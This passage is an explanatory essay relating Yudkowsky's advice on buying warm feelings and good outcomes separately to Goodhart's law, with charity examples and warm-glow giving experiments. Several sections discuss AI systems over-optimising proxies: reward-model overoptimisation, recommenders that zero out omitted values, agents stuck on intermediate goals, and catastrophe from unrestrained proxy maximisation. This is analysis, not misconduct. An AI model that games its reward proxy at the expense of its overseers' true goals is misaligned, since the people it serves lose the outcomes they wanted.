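# Buying Warm Feelings and Good Outcomes Separately: Proxy Goals and Goodhart's Law

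## What does it mean to buy warm feelings and good outcomes separately?

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Purchase Fuzzies and Utilons Separately* is a short essay on charitable giving. Yudkowsky, an artificial intelligence researcher at a non-profit organisation, posted it on 1 April 2009 on LessWrong, a group blog about reasoning and decision-making. People who give to charity usually want to help somebody and to feel good about having helped, and some also want their friends to notice. Yudkowsky advises them to pursue these goals separately instead of looking for one gift that achieves them all. He recommends spending a little on whatever feels best, something on whatever impresses people if that matters to the giver, and most of the money on whatever does the most good, regardless of how it feels.

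The title of Yudkowsky's essay contains two coined words, "fuzzies" and "utilons". LessWrong's wiki entry *Fuzzies* defines a fuzzy as a hypothetical unit of the warm feeling that people get from believing they have done good. A utilon, as Yudkowsky uses the word, is a unit of good done, counted impartially, so a benefit to a stranger weighs as much as the same benefit to a neighbour, and the giver's feelings about it make no difference. No instrument can measure either quantity, but the words are useful because they let Yudkowsky ask how much warm feeling or how much good a dollar buys.

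### The lawyer and the open trunk

Yudkowsky starts from an old puzzle in economics, which he had described the day before in *Money: The Unit of Caring* (2009). A lawyer volunteers for an hour at a soup kitchen, but could have worked an extra hour at the office and earned enough to hire someone to work at the kitchen for five hours. The reasoning rests on comparative advantage, David Ricardo's principle that people produce more together when each does the work in which they have the greatest relative advantage and trades for the rest. A blogger at Econlib (2011) likewise concluded that would-be volunteers should work the extra hours, donate the earnings, and let the people who need a meal buy soup from staff whose wages cover what their time is worth elsewhere.

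Yudkowsky allows exceptions. People who cannot find more paid work may have only their time to give, and a soup kitchen that needs legal help benefits when a lawyer sets aside a solid block of hours for it. He also accepts that the lawyer may keep serving soup to stay motivated. In that case the lawyer should also donate the pay from some of the office hours. The donation feeds people efficiently, so the hour at the kitchen only needs to keep the lawyer motivated.

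Yudkowsky's next example is from his own life. While out walking, he passed a station wagon in a driveway with its trunk open. Nobody was unloading it, so he knocked at the house, rang the bell, and learned that the trunk had been left open by accident. Since he already worked for a non-profit, he felt he had to ask if he could have helped people more with the minute or so this took. He does not try to show that the errand was the best use of that time. Instead, he says that small kindnesses restore his willpower much more efficiently than, say, listening to music, and he suspects his altruism would fade if he made a habit of walking past problems. Because these benefits are to himself, he calls the act a "selfish good deed". He was surprised that thinking of it this way did not spoil the warm feeling. As long as he knocks and somebody thanks him, he feels that he has done his good deed for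 the day.

He recommends buying the two separately only to readers who find, as he did, that an openly selfish good deed still feels good, and he warns that different things work for different people. A reader whose warm feeling depends on believing that the act was the best available, or wholly selfless, could lose the feeling by acknowledging that they did it to feel good.

One commenter on the essay objected that Yudkowsky gave up nothing by spending the minute. He was out for a walk and would not have been working then, and he probably did not start work a minute later the next day because of it. This is a fair point and makes the trunk a weak example of a trade-off. Another commenter remarked that time is much less fungible than money, meaning that one minute cannot replace another as readily as one dollar can.

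### Three purchases and a ratio

The trade-off is clearer with money, and Yudkowsky illustrates it with advice to an imaginary new billionaire. For warm feelings, the billionaire should find a hard-working, poor woman who is about to drop out of a state college because her husband's hours were cut, and give her a cashier's cheque for $10,000, personally but anonymously. For status, the billionaire should give $100,000 to the most fashionable cause available at that price. Yudkowsky suggests an X-Prize, one of a series of public competitions for technical feats, and tells the billionaire to attend the press events and brag about it for five years. Giving to the student anonymously helps keep the two purchases separate, because it brings the billionaire no public praise.

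The rest of the charity budget goes wherever it buys the most expected utilons per dollar. "Expected" means weighted by probability, so a one-in-a-hundred chance of helping 1,000 people counts the same as certainly helping ten. Yudkowsky wants the billionaire to make this calculation without scope insensitivity (feelings that don't grow in proportion to the number of people who benefit) or ambiguity aversion (the dislike of bets whose odds are unknown). The billionaire gives to the top charity until the next dollar would do more good at the second, then gives to the second.

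Yudkowsky compares this with a single cheque for $10 million to a breast-cancer charity. He thinks the cheque is laudable and far better than spending the money on parties. But it brings much less euphoria than being present when one person's life turns around, and it is less interesting to talk about than an X-Prize. He also thinks at least a thousand neglected charities could do orders of magnitude more good with the money, though he gives no figures for this. The cheque is a compromise option, chosen because it serves several aims fairly well at once. Yudkowsky prefers to split the budget and spend each part on the best option for one aim.

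Some of his readers thought a single gift could provide both warm feelings and good outcomes. One commenter said that Kiva, a charity that makes loans to poor borrowers, did the most good for the money and also gave the strongest warm feeling, because each repayment showed that the loan had worked. Another asked whether giving a smaller sum in person to one recipient, and then following that person's progress, would have produced a stronger feeling. The exchange did not settle the matter, and there is no general answer, because whether buying the two separately works better than one gift that provides both depends on which options exist and what they cost.

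Givers who are not rich cannot buy in bulk, but they can still buy warm feelings, status and good outcomes separately. For warm feelings, Yudkowsky suggests a cheap charity whose beneficiaries the giver can meet, volunteering at a soup kitchen, or holding doors open for old ladies. For status, he suggests nice clothes. The hour of volunteering that looked like a mistake at the start of the essay is worthwhile if the volunteer counts it as a way to get warm feelings.

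Yudkowsky also limits how much the feelings may cost. The billionaire should spend at least 20 times as much on utilons as on fuzzies, so the $10,000 for the student calls for $200,000 or more to the best charity. He describes the 5% as overhead for "keeping yourself altruistic". The lawyer's figures show how little such a ratio gives up. Suppose that the lawyer has 21 hours to donate and that each office hour pays for five hours of help at the kitchen:

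- 21 hours at the office pay for 105 hours of help.
- 20 hours at the office and one at the kitchen come to 101 hours of help.
- 21 hours at the kitchen are 21 hours of help.

The mixed plan sacrifices less than 4% of the possible good and still includes an hour of serving soup.

The ratio leaves out status, which Yudkowsky thinks has essentially nothing to do with altruism. He compares the X-Prize donation with a speedboat of the same price that would impress the same friends. The one condition on the fuzzy act is that it "really should be helpful rather than actively harmful". It may be a very inefficient way of helping, but it can't be a gift that delights the giver and hurts the recipient, however much the giver donates separately for good outcomes.

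Yudkowsky does not derive the number 20; he says only that a 5% overhead seems reasonable. Three days later, Brian Tomasik (2009) gave part of an argument for it in *Yudkowsky on "Purchase Fuzzies and Utilons Separately"*, a post on a utilitarian discussion forum. He wrote that giving 95% to high-risk causes with a high expected value and 5% to help that the donor can observe directly is nearly as good as giving everything to the former, and may be much easier to live with. He added that people do not need to accomplish much direct good in order to feel warm. Another forum member doubted that the advice would interest anyone, because utilitarians tend not to worry about warm feelings and other people would not find the argument relevant. Tomasik replied that he might well take the advice himself. He found it hard to go through life knowing that his efforts would almost certainly make no difference,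 as is usually the case when someone pursues a tiny chance of an enormous benefit.

A single budget with a 5% slice for feelings is a simplification, for a reason Yudkowsky gave slightly earlier in the same series of posts. In *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes*, he wrote that people keep their dollars in different mental accounts, and that hearing about one more cause may increase the total a donor is willing to give. If the student would otherwise have spent the $10,000 on a holiday, the donation takes nothing from the best charity, so the 20-to-1 rule is not needed to protect it.

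### Warm feelings as a proxy

Yudkowsky's essay does not mention Goodhart's law, so connecting the two is an interpretation. The true objective is what a person ultimately wants, whether or not anyone can measure it. A proxy is a quantity that the person can measure or feel and uses in place of the true objective. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking the true objective once people select or optimise for the proxy. *Goodhart's Imperius*, an essay based on a class taught at rationality workshops around 2017, gives the usual wording: "any measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure".

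A donor who wants to do good might pick charities by how good each gift feels. The donor's true objective is the good done, and the warm feeling is a proxy for it. The proxy is loose because the feeling depends on what the donor sees and believes, and a donor can believe a gift did good when it didn't. LessWrong's wiki entry says people can earn fuzzies through psychological tricks "without regard for efficiency". In Yudkowsky's open trunk example, a mild case, one minute of help and a thank-you produced a whole day's worth of the feeling.

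In Tomasik's example, a donor may get more fuzzies from seeing 5 utilons in one area and 3 in another than from seeing 10 in the first area alone. If that donor chooses by feel, they produce 8 utilons instead of 10 and can't tell from the feeling that anything was lost. A donor who searches harder for the best feeling will tend to find the charities that are best at producing feelings, which may not be the ones that do the most good.

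Buying the two separately deals with this by keeping warm feelings out of the decision where they serve as a proxy for good outcomes. The giver can still spend a small sum on warm feelings, but allocates the large sum by calculating outcomes. Yudkowsky comes closest to stating the problem in Goodhart's terms when he tells ordinary givers to enjoy their warm feelings but not to confuse buying them with buying utilons.

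The interpretation does not cover the whole essay, though. Much of what Yudkowsky complains about is compromise, which does not require mistaking a proxy for the goal. His typical rich donor may know that feelings, status and good done are different things, and still go wrong by trying to get all three from one cheque, which ends in "vague pushes along all three dimensions".

*Principled Satisficing To Avoid Goodhart* (2024), a later LessWrong post that links to the essay, does apply Goodhart's law to a person's own feelings. Its writer uses joy as a measurement after trying something new, but avoids maximising it. "Satisficing" means settling for a result that is good enough. Yudkowsky instead lets the giver pursue fuzzies as efficiently as possible and relies on the small budget to limit the damage.

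### Does "utilon" cover everything a person values?

Commenters on the essay disagreed about its vocabulary. One protested that "utilons are all I purchase". This commenter's values had a local part (personal happiness and the happiness of people close by) and a global part (strangers and the future of humanity). Warm feelings and status belonged to the local part, so buying them was buying utilons too. The commenter agreed with the advice but would have phrased it as buying big-picture and small-picture utility separately.

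Another commenter traced the confusion to two theories. Utilitarianism adds up value across individuals, while expected utility theory adds it up across the possible outcomes of one decision-maker's choice, where value can include anything the decision-maker cares about. The commenter proposed keeping "utilon" for the utilitarian sense and using "util" for the expected utility sense. Yudkowsky's own usage added to the confusion, because *Money: The Unit of Caring*, published one day earlier, uses "expected utilons" as the common currency for everything worth doing.

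If the word does cover everything a person values, there is one total to maximise, and fuzzies contribute to it. The right split then follows from a balance principle that Yudkowsky credits to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Under this principle, resources are well allocated when moving a dollar from one use to another brings no gain. Someone who greatly enjoys helping people face to face might be right to spend far more than 5% on it, so the 20-to-1 ratio is at most a rule of thumb. The Goodhart reading also weakens, because the warm feeling is part of the true objective as well as a poor guide to the rest of it.

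If utilons are impartial good only, the giver's pleasure counts as one person's pleasure among billions, and money spent on producing it is almost entirely wasted. This reading suits the essay better, since Yudkowsky treats utilons, fuzzies and status as separate things to buy and limits how much fuzzies may cost relative to utilons. But he then has to justify spending money on fuzzies. One commenter asked why it was acceptable to spend $110,000, the student's cheque plus the X-Prize donation, on catering to "primate impulses".

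### Are fuzzies an end in themselves or upkeep?

One commenter argued that Yudkowsky does not want fuzzies at all, and buys them only because he would lose the motivation to be altruistic without them, as a driver buys oil for an engine. Yudkowsky's remarks about restoring willpower and about overhead support this reading. But he also lists finding altruism pleasurable among the "perfectly legitimate motives" for a good deed, and he lets the billionaire buy status with no altruistic excuse.

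If warm feelings are bought to keep a donor generous, they are worth buying only if they pay for themselves. Suppose a donor spends $1 on them for every $20 on good outcomes. Leaving aside the good that the feel-good act itself does, that dollar is worth spending if the donor's total giving would otherwise fall by more than about 4.8%. Whether it would is a factual question about the donor, and someone whose generosity never flags should spend nothing on warm feelings. One commenter advised readers to wean themselves off the need for warm feelings, then revised this to getting them from friends and family instead of from people in distress. Keeping donors generous also answers only part of the complaint about the $110,000. It can justify the student's $10,000, but Yudkowsky never claimed that the $100,000 for status kept anyone altruistic.

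If a person wants the feelings for their own sake, the feelings need no such return. Weaning oneself off them would then be a sacrifice, and the 20-to-1 ratio would be a moral judgement about how much a generous person may spend on private pleasure. Yudkowsky's wording also fits this reading, since he describes himself as a "dispassionate judge" who validates the spending.

A commenter with fundraising experience raised a different difficulty under a later copy of the essay on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, the movement that looks for the giving that does the most good per dollar. The commenter liked that Yudkowsky makes room for warm feelings, but objected to telling people that their gifts to churches, soup kitchens and school fundraisers serve only to keep them interested enough to fund "important causes". This undervalues the help those gifts provide, the commenter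 wrote, and will make donors defensive without changing where they give. A person who supports their own synagogue may want that community to last, and would not accept a warm feeling in its place. That gift does not obviously fit any of Yudkowsky's three purchases, unless utilons include everything a person values.

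## How does maximising a proxy lead away from what was wanted?

Choosing charities by how good each gift feels can go wrong for several reasons. The feeling may be only a rough guide to how much good a gift does. The most moving charity may be so unlike those the donor has known that the feeling is no longer a guide at all. The donor or a fundraiser may have found a way to produce the feeling without doing any good. These failures have different remedies, and even a rough guide can leave the donor better off than picking at random.

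*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts such failures into four kinds: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The scheme comes from Garrabrant's blog post *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017). In the 2018 paper's simple model of selection, somebody has a true objective that they can't act on directly, so they score the options on a proxy and accept only those above a cut-off. Raising the cut-off increases the optimisation pressure.

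### A high score is partly a lucky error

Regressional failure occurs because selecting for a high proxy score also selects for error in the proxy. If a donor rates many charities by their annual reports, a charity can earn a high rating by doing a lot of good or by hiring a good writer, and the top-rated charity has probably done both. Garrabrant's example is that height helps in basketball, but the best player, whom he puts at only 6′3″, is probably better than a random seven-footer in his twenties.

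A worked case shows the size of the effect. Let a charity's proxy score be the good it does plus an error, and let the two be independent, so that neither gives any information about the other. Both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0, where 0 stands for the average charity. The good done has a standard deviation of 1 and the error has a standard deviation of 3. The expected good is then the score multiplied by the share of the proxy's variance that comes from good:

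expected good = score × 1² / (1² + 3²) = score / 10

On average, a charity that scores 10 therefore does 1 unit of good, and the other 9 points are error. Only about one charity in 1,300 scores that high, yet about one in seven charities with this score does less good than the average charity.

A donor who scores 10 charities on the proxy and picks the top one gets about 0.5 units of good on average. Scoring 100 charities raises this to about 0.8 units, and scoring 1,000 raises it to about 1.0. If the donor could see the good directly, the same searches would bring 1.5, 2.5 and 3.2 units. Using the proxy wastes about two thirds of what the search could have achieved, but a longer search never leaves this donor worse off on average.

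The gap between the top candidate's score and its actual good widens as more candidates are ranked. The top score rises from about 5 in a field of 10 to about 10 in a field of 1,000, much faster than the actual good does. Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, calls this widening gap an "overfitting tax".

Manheim and Garrabrant write that nobody can avoid regressional failure, because selecting on any inexact measure also selects for its error. It is also the easiest kind to handle. *Embedded Agency* (2019) recommends correcting for it with Bayes' rule, which in this example means dividing every score by ten. The correction leaves the ranking unchanged, so *Goodhart Taxonomy* advises choosing the option with the highest proxy score when regressional failure is the only problem.

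That advice assumes that all the scores are equally noisy. Suppose one charity scores 10 with an error of standard deviation 3, and another scores 4 with an error of standard deviation 1. The expected good is 1 for the first and 2 for the second, so the donor should choose the charity with the lower score. If a donor knows that some charities' appeals vary widely in how strongly they move people, for reasons unrelated to results, the donor should discount the feelings those appeals produce more heavily.

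The example also assumes that the error is independent of the good. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop this assumption. They show that at high scores the expected good still grows in proportion to the score, with the slope

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of the good, b is the variance of the error, and c is their covariance, which is negative when charities that do more good tend to have lower errors. Their proof covers cases where the good varies more than the error, and there the slope is always positive. In the charity example the error varies more, so a strong negative covariance can reverse the slope. If c is −2, the slope is −1/6, and a charity that scores 6 does 1 unit *less* good than the average charity. Choosing by feeling would then be worse than choosing at random, even with ordinary bell curves.

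Even when the errors are independent, the score is a much weaker proxy for good among the top-scoring charities. The correlation between score and good is 0.32 across the whole field, but only about 0.09 among charities scoring above 10. A donor can use the score to draw up a better shortlist, but it is nearly useless for choosing within that shortlist. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this pattern benign because the correlation vanishes while the expected good keeps rising.

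### When a few errors are enormous

If errors follow a normal distribution, huge ones almost never happen. Other distributions have heavier tails, so the chance of an error falls more slowly as its size grows. Under a power law, for example, doubling the size of an error divides its chance by the same number, however large the error is. If errors have heavy tails and the good done does not, an extreme score is much more likely to come from an enormous error than from enormous good.

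Suppose that one charity in every 1,000 runs a campaign so affecting that it adds 100 points to its score, whatever the charity achieves. The other charities have normal errors, as before. This is a crude stand-in for a heavy tail, but it shows what happens as the donor becomes choosier:

| Cut-off score | Average good above it, normal errors only | Average good above it, with the campaigns |
|---|---|---|
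| 5 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 2.05 | 0.00 |

When some charities have campaigns, the average good done by the charities that pass peaks at a cut-off slightly below 8. By a cut-off of 20, almost every charity that passes has a campaign, and the donor does only about as well as picking at random.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, describe how the outcome depends on the two tails:

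- When the good has a heavier tail than the error, more selection keeps helping.
- As the error's tail becomes heavier relative to that of the good, the correlation between score and good among the top scorers falls to zero, and further selection is useless.
- With a still heavier error tail, the correlation turns negative. Raising the cut-off then lowers the expected good, in the worst case without limit.

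Maier and colleagues draw on *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* by El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), who found that, among the top scores, the score and the good are negatively correlated when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the good has. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs cover only particular families of distributions, so comparing tails is a well-supported rule of thumb, not a general theorem.

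Whether heavy selection is "harmful" also depends on what it is compared with. If the error is independent of the good, charities that do more good are always at least as likely to pass a given cut-off as charities that do less. The average good done by charities above the cut-off therefore can't be lower than the average for the whole field. Heavy selection can lose the gains from lighter selection, as in the table, but on average it can't do worse than choosing at random.

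That floor disappears when the errors depend on how much good an option achieves. Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse a case in which the options that achieve least tend to have the largest errors, as might happen if charities with few results put the most effort into their appeals. The expected good then falls towards its minimum as the cut-off rises. If the error's shape parameter is 3, doubling an already high cut-off divides the expected good by four. If it is 4, which gives the error a lighter tail, doubling the cut-off divides the expected good by eight. A heavier tail can therefore slow the decline when errors are dependent, although it makes things worse when they are independent.

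Maier and colleagues argue that harmful selection is a plausible default for general-purpose AI systems, because the gap between proxy and goal can grow in any of the many directions the proxy leaves unconstrained. They accept that nobody can check this in advance, since nobody can write down the true goal, so the claim is a judgement about plausibility and is not based on measured tails. Charity might be a more favourable case. If a few charities do orders of magnitude more good than the rest, as Yudkowsky believes, the good done also has a heavy tail, and a very high score is more likely to reflect good actually done.

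### Beyond the range where the proxy worked

Extremal failure occurs when maximising a proxy leads to options unlike those in which the proxy was found to track the goal. A donor might notice that charities with low administrative costs tend to do more good. This pattern may hold among charities that spend between 10% and 40% of their income on administration. If the donor then looks for the lowest percentage, they may find a charity that spends nothing on administration and so has nobody to keep accounts or check whether supplies arrive.

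Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can happen. The donor may have fitted too simple a rule, such as a straight line through a relationship that bends outside the observed range. Or the relationship itself may change at some point, as when wind speed stops rising with height in the same way above a certain layer of the atmosphere. In both cases the old observations were accurate. *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives the example of the taste for sugar, which guided people towards nutrition when sugar was scarce but makes them less healthy now that they can have as much as they like.

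Bayes' rule is less help here, because the donor has no data from the range that matters. *Embedded Agency* compares the earlier case to interpolation, which estimates values within the range of the data, and this one to extrapolation, which estimates values outside it. Because the change can be sharp, a proxy that has worked well so far can fail with little warning. Garrabrant suggests choosing an option with a high score, but not one so high that the option is unlike those already seen. One method is quantilisation, which picks at random from, say, the top tenth of options instead of taking the best.

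### Raising the score directly

Causal failure happens when someone changes the proxy without changing the objective. Suppose well-run charities help people more and also send more thank-you letters. A donor can reasonably use the letters to choose between charities, but paying a charity to send more letters doesn't get anyone more help. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes a parallel in AI training, where longer answers tend to be better because they contain more information, but rewarding length may make answers longer without making them better.

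*Goodhart Taxonomy* gives a way to test for this kind of failure, because it disappears when a person selects among existing options instead of intervening. A donor who only compares letters would therefore avoid it.

Better information doesn't always stop a proxy from leading away from the goal. In an example from Manheim and Garrabrant, a planner uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to put windmills. The model may be accurate at first, but building enough windmills in one area slows the wind and makes the model wrong.

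### Raising somebody else's score

Adversarial failure involves a second party with its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish cases in which that party exploits a metric already in use from cases in which an incentive creates the problem. To illustrate the second kind, they use a story they treat as possibly legendary, in which British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. A funder who pays a school charity for each child enrolled might similarly get a long register and empty classrooms.

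A charity can exploit a funder's proxy even when nobody has offered a bounty. In the simplest model, the proxy is the good done plus some other factor, and a charity that knows this concentrates on whatever raises both that factor and its own income. When the funder selects by the proxy, it then favours the charity's aims, most of all at the top of the ranking. Manheim and Garrabrant connect this with Campbell's law, which holds that the more decisions depend on a social indicator, the more people put pressure on it and distort it.

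Garrabrant considers adversarial failure the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law. He writes that it is very hard to avoid and that people understand little about how to do so. He suggests keeping the proxy secret, but doubts this would work against a much more intelligent adversary.

### What the proxy leaves out

A proxy can also fail because it is incomplete, even with no noise and no adversary. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and an optimiser whose proxy includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better for the person, but each uses up a shared resource. They prove that if the optimiser settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum.

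When the proxy is maximised, every omitted attribute must be at its minimum. If one were higher, the optimiser could improve the proxy score by lowering it slightly and using the freed resource to raise an attribute in the proxy.

For example, the staff of a night shelter might divide their hours between filling beds, serving meals, helping guests find work and checking on them after they leave. If donors reward only beds filled and meals served, each hour spent on the other two tasks lowers the shelter's score. Staff who maximise the score will stop doing those tasks, even if they mean the guests no harm.

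How much utility is lost depends on how the attributes trade off against each other. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of an online content recommender. The designer values advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four scores can sum to no more than 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. As the system optimises the proxy, total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. If no score can go below zero, the highest possible total is 20, with 5 on each attribute. Maximising the proxy gives about 7.1 each on revenue and engagement and zero on the others, for a total of about 14.1.

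Another theorem gives conditions under which the loss can be made arbitrarily large. For every level of utility, the feasible states that reach it must form a closed and bounded set, so no attribute can change without limit while total utility stays above that level. The minimum for an omitted attribute must also be low enough. Without the first condition, neglecting an attribute may do no harm. If the four attributes were equally valuable and the staff could trade them one for one, moving an hour from one to another would leave the total unchanged. The theorem is therefore most worrying when gaining a little more of the measured attribute means giving up a lot of something else that matters.

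A proxy can also lead away from the final goal by rewarding a step towards it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines an agent that can stay at an intermediate goal or go on to the final one, after which it must spend a long time in an ordinary state. If the proxy gives even a small reward for the intermediate goal, the agent can earn a higher average reward by staying there. Similarly, a charity that counted money raised as a small success in itself could keep raising funds each year and put off the project the money was for.

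### Some optimisation may still help

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove that optimising an imperfect proxy a limited amount can help. They compare two highly capable agents, one that maximises a fixed proxy without restraint and one that is penalised for moving away from its starting behaviour. Under their assumptions, the unrestrained agent produces a catastrophic outcome unless the proxy contains an impractically large amount of information about the true objective.

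In the charity example, the starting behaviour is to divide the money equally among charities the donor knows nothing about yet. The donor then shifts money towards those with higher proxy scores. The strength of this shift, λ, represents optimisation pressure. Each extra point of proxy score multiplies a charity's share by e^λ. With λ at 0.1, one more point brings about 10% more money. With λ at 5, it brings nearly 150 times as much, and almost everything goes to the top scorer.

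Marklund and colleagues call their result "Goldilocks' Law". However little information about the true objective a designer can pass on, some proxy within that limit, combined with some value of λ, does better on average than the best choice made with no information. The proof assumes a finite number of possible policies and outcomes, and a real chance that some options that looked equally good at the start are better than others, since otherwise a tilt would gain nothing.

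The theorem shows that a suitable proxy exists, but the proxy somebody already has may not be suitable. In the earlier case where the slope was −1/6, even a slight tilt towards higher scores would do harm. The theorem also doesn't show how to find the right λ. The donor in the table would do best with a cut-off a little under 8, but could only discover this by measuring the good directly, which would make the proxy hardly necessary.

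### A donor who follows the feeling

Regressional failure applies to any donor guided by feeling, because some gifts will feel better than their results justify. If feelings track even loosely how much good a gift does, and the errors are modest and unrelated to that good, the donor does much less good than the money could have done, but still more than by choosing at random. Experiments on donors can test whether feelings do track the good a gift does.

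The other mechanisms depend on what the donor does. There is little risk of extremal failure in giving to the most moving of three familiar local charities. The risk is greater when the donor searches thousands of online appeals for the most moving one, because the winner may be a rare case in which a brilliant campaign outweighs everything else. Causal failure begins when the donor tries to strengthen the feeling itself, for instance by asking for more photographs or paying for a visit to the project. This does no harm if the donor knows that the visit is for pleasure, but it is a mistake to take the stronger feeling as evidence that the project works better.

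Charities also compete to give donors warm feelings, which makes the problem harder than if those feelings were only a noisy measure of the good done. Suppose one charity spends $10 of every $100 on appeals and another spends $40. If the second charity's appeals move donors to give more, it will grow faster, although it has only $60 left for the work while the first has $90. This can happen without deception, because fundraisers can send out two versions of a letter, keep the one that brings in more, and repeat. Donors can't keep this proxy secret either, because fundraisers have similar feelings and can see which letters bring in money. A charity that depends on donors' feelings also has a reason to cut whatever donors never see, which is the omitted-attribute problem.

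Yudkowsky's split budget reduces the donor's exposure to this problem. If a donor spends $1 on warm feelings for every $20 on good outcomes, an appeal that exploits those feelings can capture at most $1 of every $21. One donor doing this won't change how charities raise money, but many donors doing it would make emotional appeals less profitable.

Goodhart's law also applies to the other $20. An estimate of good done per dollar is a proxy with its own errors and omissions, and charities that depend on it have a reason to improve the estimate instead of the work. But a donor can check an estimate against a second one, which is difficult to do with a feeling. *Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests choosing with one proxy and using a second, whose errors are independent, to judge how much good to expect. A donor could rank charities by one evaluator's figures, then judge the top charity by the figures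 of another evaluator who works from different data.

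## Do warm feelings track the good that is done?

People who call warm feelings a poor guide to the good done may mean any of these claims:

- The feeling is insensitive to scale. Helping 2,000 people feels much the same as helping 20.
- The feeling is unrelated to effect. A useless gift feels as good as a useful one.
- The feeling points the wrong way. The gifts that feel best do less good than the rest.

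A donor whose feelings are insensitive to scale can still tell a useful gift from a useless one, though they may pass over a charity that helps a hundred times as many people. If their feelings are unrelated to effect, following them is no better than choosing a charity at random. If their feelings favor charities that do less good, choosing at random is better.

### Andreoni's model

Economists became interested in warm feelings through studying how tax-funded grants to charities affect private donations. If people give to a charity only because they want it to have the money, they should give less when the government funds it. In practice they cut back much less than this theory predicts. In *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (1990) and a 1989 companion paper, James Andreoni proposed that people also give for a warm glow, the private satisfaction of giving apart from what the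 gift achieves.

In his model a donor's utility (how well things go by the donor's own lights) depends on three quantities:

U = u(x, G, g)

Here x is the money the donor keeps, G is the total the charity receives from everybody, and g is the donor's own gift. The gift counts twice, once as part of G and once as g. A pure altruist cares only about x and G, so they don't care who gives. A pure egoist cares only about x and g, and buys the feeling of having given the way they might buy a concert ticket. An impure altruist cares about all three.

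These donors behave differently when somebody else's money replaces their own. Suppose a donor has $100, other people give $60, and the donor's utility is ln x + a ln G + b ln g. The logarithms mean that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, while a sets the strength of altruism and b the strength of warm glow. With the weights in the table, every donor gives $20 and the charity receives $80. The government then taxes the donor $10 and gives the money to the charity.

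| Donor | a | b | Gift before the tax | Gift after the tax | Charity's new total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure altruist | 1 | 0 | $20 | $10 | $80 |
| Impure altruist | 0.5 | 0.125 | $20 | $16.15 | $86.15 |
| Pure egoist | 0 | 0.25 | $20 | $18 | $88 |

The pure altruist cuts the gift by the full $10, which economists call complete crowding out. The pure egoist cuts it by $2, and only because the tax has left them poorer. Andreoni predicts incomplete crowding out for the impure altruist, and in this example it comes to about 39 cents on the dollar.

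In this model, the warm glow depends on how much the donor gives, not on what the money does. A $20 gift produces the same glow whether the charity wastes it or uses it well. This simplification is harmless for Andreoni's purpose, which was to explain crowding out. But the model assumes that the feeling is unrelated to the effect, so it can't be evidence for that.

### Gifts that change nothing

Crumpler and Grossman (2008), in *An experimental test of warm glow giving*, fixed the charity's total in advance, which left a pure altruist no reason to give. Students at Saint Cloud State University in Minnesota each chose one of ten charities, and the experimenters promised it $10. Each student then received $10 and could give any part of it to the charity. For every dollar the student gave, the experimenters gave a dollar less, so the charity received $10 whatever the student did. One session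 used $15 instead of $10 throughout. Students used code numbers instead of names, so nobody could see who had given what.

Of the 144 students who took part, 102 could say afterwards how much the charity would receive. Of these, 57% gave something, and the average gift was about 20% of the money. Those who gave must have been paying for something other than extra help for the charity.

The design leaves some doubt about what the students were paying for. A student who gave $4 saved the experimenters $4, so some of the giving may have been meant as a kindness to them or an attempt to do what they seemed to want. Crumpler and Grossman acknowledge both possibilities. Confusion could only have increased giving, because a student who misunderstood the rules could err only by giving. After two sessions the experimenters added a short quiz just before the decision, and the share of students who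 gave fell from 77% to 51%. The early sessions also allowed students to have their names listed as donors, so the quiz may not explain the whole drop. The average gift stayed at about a fifth of the money.

In similar experiments where gifts did add to the charity's income, people gave between 30% and 50% of their money. If the samples are alike enough to compare, warm glow could account for roughly half of what people give, with the rest depending on whether the gift makes a difference. This is evidence that donors still get some reward when a gift achieves nothing, but less than when it is useful.

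Crumpler and Grossman also describe an earlier experiment by Eckel, Grossman and Johnston (2005), in which subjects started with $18 and a charity with $2, or subjects with $15 and the charity with $5. Some subjects learned only these amounts. Others learned that they had started with $20 and that a tax had moved some of it to the charity. The amounts were the same in both versions, so a pure altruist would have given the same in both. Subjects who knew about the tax gave a full dollar less for each extra dollar taxed, while those who didn't know about it gave no less. Their satisfaction seems to have depended on whether they believed they had already paid.

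A 1991 review cited by Crumpler and Grossman estimated that, outside the laboratory, each dollar of government spending crowds out between half a cent and 35 cents of private giving, compared with about 70 cents in some experiments. One explanation is that when a charity has thousands of donors, altruists have a reason to leave the giving to others, but people who want the warm glow must give to get it. If so, warm glow would account for more of the giving to large charities than of the giving in laboratories.

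### Matching money left unclaimed

Experimenters can also make gifts to one charity more productive than gifts to another and see where the money goes. Null (2011), in *Warm glow, information, and inefficient charitable giving*, did this with 205 members of Kiwanis, Lions and Rotary clubs in California, who were already donors. Each member divided $100 of research money between their own club and three development charities with similar missions (CARE, Mercy Corps and Oxfam America). They then split the development share among the three charities under several sets of matching rates. In each session, Null randomly chose one member and carried out one of their decisions with real money.

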